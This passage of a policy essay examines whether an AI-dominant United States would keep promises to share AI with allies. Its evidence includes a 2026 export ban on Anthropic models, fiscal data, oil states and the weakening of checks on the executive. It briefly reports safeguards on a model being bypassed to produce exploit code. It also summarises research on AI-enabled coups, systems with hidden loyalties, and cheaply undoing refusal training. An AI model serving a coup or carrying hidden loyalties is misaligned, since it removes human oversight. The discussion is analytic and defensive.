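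### The order of 12 June 2026

The first large American cut-off of foreign access to AI models came on 12 June 2026 and affected two Anthropic systems that share an underlying model. Mythos 5, the latest version of the hacking-capable model that the company had kept from the public in the spring, was available only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was open to the public.

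Foreign access had been growing before the ban. In early June, Anthropic said it would extend an earlier version of Mythos to 150 more organisations in 15 countries, including Australia, Japan and Germany, according to Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful AI*. The Australian technology publication Information Age reports that Australian security agencies had been using that version for only about two weeks when the ban came.

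The Commerce Department's order barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It reached the company on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter cited national security without explaining the specific concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

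The main reason, which emerged later, was that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem because weaker models already on the market could do the same, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. The American authorities were also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

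The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

The United States did not renege on a commitment by doing this. It broke no treaty and had not promised Australia or anyone else access to these models, and the foreign users had arrangements only with a private company. But the episode is evidence of how easily an American government can stop access when it wants to. An executive department acted within a day under existing export-control law, without a vote in Congress, and the 2018 statute behind those controls exempts such decisions from most ordinary court review.

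American users also got the more powerful model back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, more than 100 according to press reports, while foreign partners kept waiting. Fable 5 returned to users everywhere on 1 July. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans on Fable 5, so American customers had lost access too and had the same reason to want it back. Mythos 5 had few users, all known, so the government could easily treat foreigners differently. This fits the argument that foreigners are safer when people at home have the same claim. But Mythos 5 was also the more dangerous model, which alone could explain the extra caution.

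### What allies have received since

Allies have regained some access, slowly and unevenly. Australian agencies had not regained access to Mythos by early July, and no report that they had done so had appeared by early December. The European Union's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first offered access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The ban caused only part of that delay, since the two sides had also argued over what the agency could do with the model. By then, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not get.

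Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had worked with American companies since 2023. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until American officials had tested them. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost all access.

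The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That month, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that the testing would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

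American policy on allied access thus changed four times between June and October under the same president. Each election would add the risk of reversal described in the previous section. Some members of Congress want allies to have more reliable access. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said in November that the government should not have withheld Mythos from its closest intelligence partners and that Australia should get priority, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

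A law could guarantee allies access, but it would have to limit the Commerce Department's power to demand licences. Without that limit, the department could suspend access at short notice. Yet few legislators would want to give up the power to quickly cut off access to a model that can break into computer systems. A workable law might let the government suspend access for 30 days on stated grounds, apply the suspension to American users as well, and require a vote in Congress to extend it.

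### Did public, funded promises do better?

The table leaves out the June order because no government had promised access to the models.

| Promise | Legal form | Who knew | What was delivered | Who decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear collaboration with Britain, 1944 | Secret executive note | A handful of officials | Very little until 1958 | Congress, after Truman had begun to retreat |
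| Marshall Plan, 1948 | Statute with yearly funding | The public | About $13 billion | Congress |
| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | Speech, then a statute and agreements with each country | The public | Fuel and reactors, but no large uranium bank | The president and Congress |
| Fuel for Tarapur, 1963 | Executive agreement open to congressional review | The public | Fuel for a little over half of the 30 years | Congress |
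| American vaccine pledge, 2021 | Political commitment | The public | About 60% of the doses, most of them late | The president, then Congress |

The two promises that Congress wrote into law and funded did best, and the secret one did worst, which fits Martin's argument about legislatures. Publicity alone was not enough, since the fuel agreement and the vaccine pledge were also public but did less well.

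Five cases can't establish much, however. Suppose we count the Marshall Plan and Atoms for Peace as kept and the other three promises as broken. Even if funding by Congress made no difference, the two kept promises would be the two funded ones one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two promises out of five. If we also count the vaccine pledge as funded, because Congress had paid for the doses, the chance that both kept promises were funded rises to three in ten. The cases are also famous ones, and nobody knows how many forgotten promises would fit the pattern.

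Another explanation, which fits almost as well, is that Congress is simply willing to fund promises that are easy to keep. The United States gave away money and research reactors but withheld the design of the bomb, the only one of the three that threatened its lead. In that case, other governments would infer from a statute that the promise was easy to keep, and a statute might not help with a harder one.

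American policy in the late 1940s lets us compare promises to share technology with promises of money, made by the same country in the same period. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the only atomic bombs and by far the largest economy, so it was closer to dominance than at any time since. In those years it shut Britain, its closest ally, out of nuclear weapons research and began paying for Britain's recovery. If a democracy that dominated AI behaved the same way, its promises of money would be more credible than its promises to share its best models.

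## Would domestic checks hold if the state no longer needed its citizens' labour?

When the United States paid for the Marshall Plan, its government relied heavily on its citizens to pay taxes, produce most of what it sent to Europe and serve in its armed forces. If AI did most of this work, leaders would have less to lose by ignoring the public. The case for trusting a democracy assumes that voters, legislators and judges could still make a dominant state keep its promise, so it matters why leaders accept those checks.

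### Rights in return for taxes, work and soldiers

According to one theory, rulers concede rights because they need things that people can withhold. Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers had to bargain for the money and men they needed for war, and that representative institutions grew partly out of those bargains. The English Parliament's control of the Crown's revenue after 1688 fits this account. Margaret Levi argued in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that no government can afford to force every taxpayer to pay. Most people pay fairly willingly if they get something in return and think that others are paying too, so rulers have a reason to keep them satisfied.

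Workers and soldiers have had similar leverage. Belgian workers held a general strike in 1893 to demand the vote, and within days parliament gave it to all men over 25, though richer and better-educated men got extra votes. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to men from the age of 21, or 19 if they had served in the war.

However, a state's need for people's labour does not by itself give them rights. The Soviet Union needed workers and soldiers as much as any democracy did, but it gave them no free elections. Kuwait relies on migrant workers, who have few rights there and whom employers can easily replace. People gain rights from their work when they can refuse it together and nobody else can do it, but AI could make almost everyone replaceable.

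Selectorate theory starts instead from how many supporters a leader needs. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs.

Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend, which could provide clean water worth $100 to each citizen. If he needs only 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $1 million, which they will prefer to the water. If he needs 20 million, he can give each only $50, so he does better by providing the water. A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate is also more loyal, because a member who deserts the leader is unlikely to get a place in the next ruler's coalition.

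Automation does not change how many votes a president needs, so selectorate theory predicts that he will still have to please tens of millions of people as long as elections stay free, even if none of them pays tax. But leaders would rather need fewer supporters, and they hold back partly because a neglected population produces less to tax. In a 2009 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argued that leaders with income from natural resources or foreign aid can more easily respond to a threat of revolution by restricting the public goods that help people organise. Income from AI could give leaders the same option.

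Foreigners are outside the winning coalition, whatever its size. Before the state is dominant, paying them may secure peace, which benefits the whole coalition. Once the state is safe without paying, the coalition has less reason to want the payments to continue.

### How AI could weaken the checks

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments invest in ordinary people because those people generate revenue and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power. A closely related argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think that voting does only part of the work of keeping states responsive, and that the state's need for human workers, officials and soldiers may do more. Together, the two works suggest the following sequence:

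1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work. Income moves from wages to the owners of AI systems, chips, data centres, land and energy.
2. Governments collect less tax from workers and more from companies.
3. Schools and safety nets no longer raise future revenue, so governments lose a financial reason to pay for them.
4. Strikes lose their force because employers can manage without the strikers.
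5. AI takes over much of policing, surveillance and fighting. Governments need fewer people who might refuse an order, and they can stop protests earlier.
6. Elections continue, but a government that disappoints its voters loses little revenue, output or security by doing so.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens could lose influence without anyone planning it, as companies and governments adopt AI because it is useful. Politicians may still make the decisions in name while relying on AI to advise them, draft the laws and carry them out.

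Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, extends the argument about strikes by suggesting that AI companies could gain the power workers lose, because they could cut off whole countries, or firms they dislike, from systems everyone needs. He calls this scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very damaging outcome.

The six steps may not happen together. Drago and Laine expect robots to lag behind AI that does computer work, which would leave manual workers with some bargaining power for longer. A few thousand electricians who maintain data centres might even do more damage by striking than office workers can today. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did half of the work, they would keep much of their leverage.

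Drago and Laine also warn that a state which taxed AI companies to support its people could fall behind its rivals. A state that already dominated would have no close rivals, so it could afford to be more generous to its own citizens or to foreigners. But it would have less need of a skilled and healthy population to stay ahead.

### How much revenue would still come from workers?

In the year to September 2025, individual income taxes and payroll taxes made up 84% of US federal revenue, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). Taxes on labour made up a smaller share, because people also pay income tax on dividends, business profits and gains from selling shares.

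Tax withheld from pay is a closer measure. It made up 67% of what the government collected from October 2025 to April 2026 ($2,228 billion of $3,320 billion), according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Corporate tax and other individual taxes, which fall mostly on capital and business income, made up 24%, and customs duties and smaller sources made up the other 9%.

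Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American national income at about 60%. If that share fell to 20% while national income and tax rates stayed the same, tax revenue from wages would fall to a third of its present level. Income from capital would double from 40% to 80% of the total, so tax revenue from it would double too. The table sets today's revenue at 100.

| | Today | Wages at 20%, same tax rates | Wages at 20%, higher taxes on capital |
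|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 67 | 22 | 22 |
| Taxes on capital and business income | 24 | 48 | 69 |
| Customs and other | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Labour's part | 67% | 28% | 22% |

Labour's share of government revenue falls from two thirds to a little over a quarter, and total revenue falls by a fifth. To recover this from capital, the government would have to raise the average tax rate on capital income by just over 40%, which would reduce labour's share to 22%. Workers would contribute even less if lower wages moved them into lower tax brackets.

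These percentages understate how much leverage citizens would lose. If everyone stopped working today, most profits would stop, and so would the taxes on them. In a highly automated economy, the 72% of revenue that doesn't come from wages could keep arriving during a general strike.

Growth would not restore the leverage either. If AI also tripled national income, workers would earn as much in total as they do now and pay as much tax. But the government could lose all of that tax and still collect more than it does today.

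### What happened in oil states

Oil states are the closest thing to a test, because their governments can live on income that few citizens help to produce. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* quotes Hazem Beblawi's definition of such *rentier states*, in which the money comes from foreigners, it goes directly to the state, and only a few people produce it. AI would probably meet the last condition, but much of its income would come from domestic customers, and at present that income goes to private companies.

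In his best-known test, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending may reduce the demand for representation, oil money can pay for security forces, and an oil economy may not draw people into jobs that help them organise. All three could apply to AI, which might also take those jobs away from people who already have them.

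Comparing countries in this way has a weakness, since Saudi Arabia might have been an autocracy without any oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), with some data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic than they otherwise would have been as they relied more on oil and minerals. In some tests, greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

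Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using the same data. Foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries until the 1970s and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry, and after that autocracies with oil became less likely to turn into democracies. On this view, Haber and Menaldo found no effect because they combined a long period in which governments received little of the oil profits with a short one in which they received a lot.

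The reply is persuasive because the theory is about money that reaches the government. But the reply rests on evidence from a few decades in which many autocracies without oil became democracies, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with oil.

If Andersen and Ross are right, who receives the profits from AI matters a great deal. Carvalho expects security concerns to turn the leading AI companies into partnerships with the state, which would make their income more like that of a modern oil state. A promise to share AI's profits could have a similar effect. To pay foreigners, the government would need to collect a large share of those profits, and that revenue would make it less dependent on its own citizens.

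Oil money does not always lead rulers to neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, 159 of every 1,000 children died young in 1971, but 9 did in 2010. Infant deaths per 1,000 in Equatorial Guinea fell much more slowly, from 263 to 109.

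Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats of revolt, which frightened some rulers into sharing the money. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work in an autocracy with advanced AI, because the state could detect nearly all serious threats early.

### Norway had its institutions first

This evidence mainly concerns whether autocracies become democracies. A promise from the United States depends on whether an old democracy stays one, and the record there is better. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

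Norway, the standard example, had been a stable democracy for decades, with an honest civil service and critical media, when it found large oil reserves in 1969. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and saves most of the proceeds in a public fund, which Drago and Laine value at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Its elections and courts remain among the freest in the world after more than 50 years of oil.

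But Norway never stopped needing its people. Drago and Laine say that about 30% of its government's revenue comes from oil, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the example above, the United States would get about 61% of its revenue from capital before raising any tax rates. Norwegians also still run the hospitals, staff the ministries and serve as conscripts. So Norway shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but it provides very little evidence about whether they can survive when citizens lose the leverage of strikes and the army no longer depends on them.

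*It's the rents, stupid! The political economy of the resource curse* argues that impartial institutions can prevent the harm that resource income does, but last only if the underlying interests support them. Norwegian politicians followed their rules partly because voters and taxpayers could punish them if they didn't. An American president might inherit equally good rules while the people who benefit from them are losing the means to defend them.

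Timing would also be harder for the United States. Norway had over 20 years between finding its oil and making the first deposit in its fund. A country that expects AI to change its economy within a few years would need to pass its tax laws and set up any fund before the money arrives, while workers still pay most of the taxes.

### Checks that do not depend on labour

Retired Americans are good evidence that votes can matter without economic leverage. Most no longer work, and they cannot strike or serve in the army. Yet according to the Congressional Budget Office, Social Security and Medicare, the pension and health programmes that mainly serve them, accounted for 37% of federal spending in the year to September 2025. Politicians protect these programmes because older people vote in large numbers.

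This is what selectorate theory predicts, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about AI. Retired people paid into the system when they worked, and today's workers support it partly because they expect to benefit later. A whole population without work would have no younger taxpayers to support it.

Courts also act according to legal rules. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down a large part of President Trump's tariffs, and the government had to refund $145 billion, according to WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). The justices had no economic leverage over him. However, the refunds went to importers, which had standing to sue in American courts. A foreign government might not have standing to sue for a payment it was owed under a sharing promise.

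Rules also depend on people being willing to carry them out. If officials ignored a court order today, other officials could refuse to help them, and a government that had replaced those officials with AI would have less to fear from a refusal. (The next section examines AI-enabled coups and other ways in which a leader might escape these checks.)

Another objection is that governments can tax capital. Norway's 78% tax rate on oil profits shows that a democracy can take most of an industry's profits, but an oil company can't move an oil field. An AI company can't easily move a data centre either, though it can build its next one in another country or report its profits there.

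Recent American policy has gone the other way. Corporate income tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the first nine months of the 2026 budget year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office attributes part of the previous year's fall to a 2025 law that lets companies deduct more of their investment. Drago and Laine suggest that a rising share of revenue from companies would show the intelligence curse taking hold. But that share could fail to rise even as income moved from workers to capital, if Congress chose not to tax capital more, so labour's share of national income is a better indicator.

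Taxing capital might fund the state without restoring citizens' influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when a state taxes AI and supports its people with the proceeds, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The government would have to bargain over revenue with a handful of AI companies instead. Those companies would have a reason to defend their foreign customers' access to AI, but no reason to defend payments to foreign governments that were funded by taxes on their profits.

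Citizens might also gain AI tools of their own. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that serves individual users and spreads economic power widely. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with automated government. A voter who couldn't read a 2,000-page budget could ask such a system whether the government had made its promised transfers, which would raise q in the inequality.

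How far this helps depends on who controls the strongest systems. Drago and Laine repeat an argument from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) that bronze weapons concentrated power because bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies, and inequality fell. If the best AI needs enormous data centres, it is more like bronze. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models also shows that a government can take away tools that citizens only rent.

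### Checks that serve only citizens

Domestic checks could fail to protect foreigners in two ways. Automation could weaken elections and courts until nobody can remove or restrain the leader. Or the checks could keep working, and voters could use them to keep AI's benefits for themselves.

In the inequality, the first outcome lowers q, the chance that anyone at home punishes a broken promise. If q fell to 0.02, even a penalty (A) of 400 would give an expected penalty of only 8, against a gain of 100 from reneging. In the second outcome, q might be 0.9, but A would be zero if voters were happy to see the promise broken. The leader would then face almost no expected penalty, even though the country was still a thriving democracy.

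Norway's success is therefore only partly reassuring, because its institutions have protected the oil money for Norwegians. When gas prices soared in 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Poland's prime minister called on Norway to share its extra profits with Ukraine. Norway kept most of the money, though in 2023 it promised Ukraine 75 billion kroner (about $7 billion at the time) over five years, and it later gave more. Norway broke no promise by keeping the rest, because it had never offered to share such a windfall.

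Alaskans have been protective of their oil money too. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 1999 it asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to help balance its budget, and 83% said no. Voters who refused to spend the money on their own public services are unlikely to have been more willing to send it abroad.

National politicians know that such payments are popular. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Trump promised $5,000 to every adult American citizen if voters kept the Republicans in control of Congress, according to Reporter.gr's *Το δημοσιονομικό έλλειμμα των ΗΠΑ εκτινάσσεται σχεδόν στα $2 τρισ*. The cheques would have cost more than $1 trillion, over 140 times what Congress approved in 2024 to pay three Pacific island states for 20 years.

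A future candidate could make voters a similar offer using the foreigners' share of AI revenue. Suppose the American government collects $10 trillion a year from AI and has promised 20% of it to other countries. By stopping the transfers, it could give each of about 340 million Americans an extra $5,900 a year. But they would already receive about $23,500 each from the rest, so some might care more about keeping their country's promise than about the extra money.

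Early transfers of money or equipment would help protect foreign governments against both outcomes, while an American law would help only if elections and courts survived.

Rich voters may also share a little without being forced to. Norway gives about 1% of its national income in foreign aid, one of the highest rates in the world, while the United States has recently given about 0.2%. If the American economy tripled from its present size of roughly $30 trillion, giving 1% would provide $900 billion a year, more than four times what all the main donor countries together gave in 2024. Giving 0.2% would provide $180 billion.

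## Can an executive escape the checks on it?

Automation might take decades to reduce citizens' control over their government, but a leader who wanted to escape the checks on him could act much sooner. He could weaken Congress and the courts, act in secret, or give sensitive work to AI systems that obey only him. Any of these would lower q, the chance of punishment at home.

### Removing checks one at a time

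Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, distinguishes executive aggrandizement from a coup. In executive aggrandizement, leaders act through referendums, new laws or friendly legislatures, so they can claim a democratic mandate for each change. Turkish voters, for example, approved two dozen constitutional changes in 2010, and the president gained the power to name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges. In 2014 a new law gave the justice minister more control over the judiciary, and within six months the government had removed more than 3,000 judges.

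A foreign government that relies on a democracy's courts to enforce a promise may not notice when it loses that protection, because the people who would enforce the law can change while the law stays the same. It is easier to notice an elected leader suspending the constitution outright, but this had become rare when Bermeo wrote. It happened five times in the 1990s, and only in Niger between 2000 and 2013.

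### How experts rate American checks

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg asks several experts to score each aspect of a country's politics. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive. The US score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. V-Dem counts only 36 larger one-year drops among more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789.

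Weaker constraint by Congress accounts for much of the fall. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts legislative constraint on the American executive at 0.61, down from 0.86 a year earlier and the lowest in over a century. The score was much higher in many earlier years when the president's party controlled both houses, as it did in 2025. Judicial constraint fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

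The table compares the United States with other countries that matter in AI. The last column covers only civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive, not elections, so it is the better guide to q.

| Country, 2025 | Liberal democracy index | Checks, liberties and rule of law |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Germany | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Netherlands | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| South Korea | 0.74 | 0.91 |
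| Japan | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Taiwan | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Israel | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| United States | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Singapore | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| India | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| China | 0.04 | 0.14 |

On these figures, the democracy most likely to dominate AI has weaker checks than almost any of the democracies that might have to trust it. It scores about the same as Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959, but still far above China.

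These scores are expert judgments, and people dispute them. Liberty Nation's *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing* argues that the raters' politics make such surveys unreliable. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators think parts of the 2026 report are overstated, though they object mainly to its account of global decline. They stand by the data and call the American decline the year's big story. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the American score, so the country's exact rank means little.

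Other ratings show a smaller fall. Freedom House, an American research group, gave the United States 81 out of 100 for 2025, down from more than 90 a decade earlier, according to *U.S. democracy ratings hit new lows as public dissatisfaction grows, report finds* (2026). Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* reports that political scientists rated American democracy at 67 out of 100 in November 2024, 53 in April 2025 and 60 in July 2026. V-Dem's scores stop at the end of 2025, so they don't cover the later part of that recovery.

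The charge of bias is weaker when judges and practising lawyers report the same problem. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) describes a survey of federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors, who saw executive overreach and a separation of powers that was working badly. It is therefore fairly clear that checks on the executive have weakened, but not by how much.

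The public is more divided. In 2025 the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of American democracy was the widest since the surveys began in 2017, according to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025). A president has less to fear from weakening a check if his own voters don't think he has weakened it.

### Foreign aid, tariffs and Anthropic

Three disputes since 2025 tested American checks more directly, and the one about money for foreigners went worst.

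In August 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid that it had already approved. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president withhold money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers such a request. If Congress does nothing, he must then release it. But Trump asked about a month before the money expired on 30 September, so if Congress did nothing, the money could expire before he had to release it. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, considers this manoeuvre illegal.

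A federal judge ordered the administration to spend the money. On 26 September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding $4 billion while the case continued, and the funds expired four days later. The Court thought the aid groups bringing the case probably had no right to sue under the 1974 act, which expressly gives that right to the head of the watchdog. The Court did not decide whether the manoeuvre was lawful. Three justices dissented.

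A president may be able to withhold money that Congress has approved, at least when the money is about to expire and nobody with a clear right to sue is willing to do so. A law funding a promise to share AI could fix both weaknesses by keeping the money available until the government spends it and giving a named American trustee the right to sue for it. Neither provision would help if Congress agreed with the president to cancel the money, as it did in July 2025 when it voted to cancel about $8 billion of other foreign aid.

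In the tariff case, by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026, by six votes to three, that a 1977 emergency law did not let the president impose tariffs. Two of the three justices Trump had appointed joined the majority. Trump attacked the justices, but the government paid the refunds described earlier. He then imposed a 10% global tariff under another law, which Nord and colleagues see as circumventing the Court. That seems too harsh, because the second law caps such tariffs at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. Still, the government had collected the unlawful tariffs for about a year before the ruling. A country that lost access to AI for a year might never recover its position, even if a court then ruled in its favour.

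The third dispute concerned Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon and was separate from the June order on foreign access. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with other military contractors. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's action, finding that it was probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Geo News (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic was still pursuing its lawsuit.

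Anthropic, like the importers in the tariff case, could go to court to defend its rights under American law, but a foreign government might be unable to.

### What Congress and voters cannot see

Secrecy also lowers q, as it did for Roosevelt's hidden promise to Britain. In the earlier example, the leader of a dominant state kept his promise only if q was at least about 0.25. If voters who knew of the breach would remove him 30% of the time, they would need an 83% chance of finding out for q to reach 0.25.

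American law allows much secrecy in the very areas where a dominant state might use its advantage. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons through special access programmes. Patell and Guest explain that the defence secretary can "waive" normal reporting on some of these programmes, so that only the senior members of a few committees and designated staff learn the details. New weapons designed by AI would be obvious candidates.

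The president normally has to tell the two congressional intelligence committees about a covert operation before it begins. In "extraordinary circumstances" he can tell only eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight, and after 180 days he can extend the restriction by stating that those circumstances still apply. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion", which the law doesn't define. Patell and Guest think that these exceptions could let a president keep Congress uninformed indefinitely.

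The Gang of Eight includes leaders of both parties, so the opposition would know something. But opposition leaders could not tell voters what they knew, and in Schultz's theory an opposition is useful to foreigners because it speaks in public.

President Reagan used this kind of secrecy to break a public commitment. In January 1986, he approved secret arms sales to Iran while his government was urging other countries not to arm it, and he ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. Voters didn't find out until a Lebanese magazine exposed the sales that November. Reagan's approval rating then fell from 67% to 46% within a month, but he served out his term.

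Presidents can avoid Congress's limits on open attacks too. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to end the fighting within 60 days unless Congress approves it. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger. An attack by automated systems would put no Americans in danger, so a future president could make this argument more easily.

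A careless reform could leave the same gap. A 2014 bill that Congress never passed would have required the president to consult Congress over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that a strike using AI might meet neither condition. They suggest banning waived status for weapons derived from AI, setting a fixed deadline for covert-action notices, and requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. These changes would raise q for a promise of restraint if the president obeyed them.

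### Systems that would not refuse

Laws restrain a leader only if people refuse to help him break them. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got inside to vote down the decree within hours, and the troops withdrew. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said the quick vote was possible because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

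In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen if leaders no longer needed such people. They describe three ways AI could help a small group take power, even in an established democracy.

| Route | How it weakens existing checks | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him | Nobody is left in a position to refuse an unlawful order | Systems for government use must follow the law and refuse to help with a coup |
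| Somebody builds hidden loyalties into systems that appear neutral | Overseers approve systems that will later serve one person | Outside audits, and strong security during development |
| A few people have the most capable systems to themselves | Rivals, courts and legislators can't match their planning or see what they are doing | Developers report capabilities and give several independent bodies access |

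The first route, executive aggrandizement, is the most relevant to a government's promise. It usually takes years because a leader has to find loyal judges, generals and civil servants. With capable AI, the leader could fill thousands of posts at once with copies of one loyal system. Other states would then face an extreme case of the type shift problem, in which a government's aims change after they have accepted its lead.

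Human refusal is an imperfect safeguard too. In 1992 the Peruvian army helped President Alberto Fujimori close Congress. An AI system that reliably followed the law might be a better check than frightened conscripts. But somebody has to decide what the system treats as lawful, and a president who controlled its weights could have it retrained. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. A ban on retraining would therefore need an enforcer outside the executive, such as a congressional office with its own engineers and a legal right to inspect the systems.

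Military officers could object that if a system stops to question orders, it might fail in a real war. A serious democratic objection is that companies nobody elected would be deciding what an elected government may do. The Pentagon took roughly this view in its dispute with Anthropic, insisting that it should be free to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Congress could answer this objection by writing the limits into law, so that a company refusing to supply an illegal system would be obeying legislators.

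The dispute also showed that one company's refusal can be a weak check on an executive. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day, though it said its contract contained similar limits. Buying from several suppliers protects a government against hidden loyalties in any one company's models, but also makes it easier for a leader to replace a supplier that refuses a request.

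The White House Accord of September 2026 does little about this. Trump called it "morally binding", according to IANS, but it is voluntary. The controls and audits described earlier all cover how companies manage their systems, and none gives Congress or a court a way to learn that the government has asked for a system loyal to the president.

Nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup, so any estimate of how likely one is is guesswork. For now, armies and ministries depend on people. Other governments could watch for signs that this is changing, such as automated units that answer directly to the president's office, or contracts that drop the requirement to follow the law.

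### Do weaker checks lead to broken agreements?

A leader who escapes his checks doesn't necessarily break promises to other states. He may even find it easier to keep an unpopular promise, since he can ignore voters who want the money spent at home. There is little direct research on whether governments that weaken democracy leave or violate more agreements.

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied about 200 withdrawals from international organisations since 1945 in *Hello, Goodbye* (2019). They found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members or when important members had already left, and that nationalism was not the main cause. But nationalist governments don't always weaken democracy, and leaving an organisation is different from breaking a specific bargain. Leeds's finding is more relevant because it shows that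 changes in how a state makes policy predict broken alliances, but it covers changes towards democracy as well as away from it.

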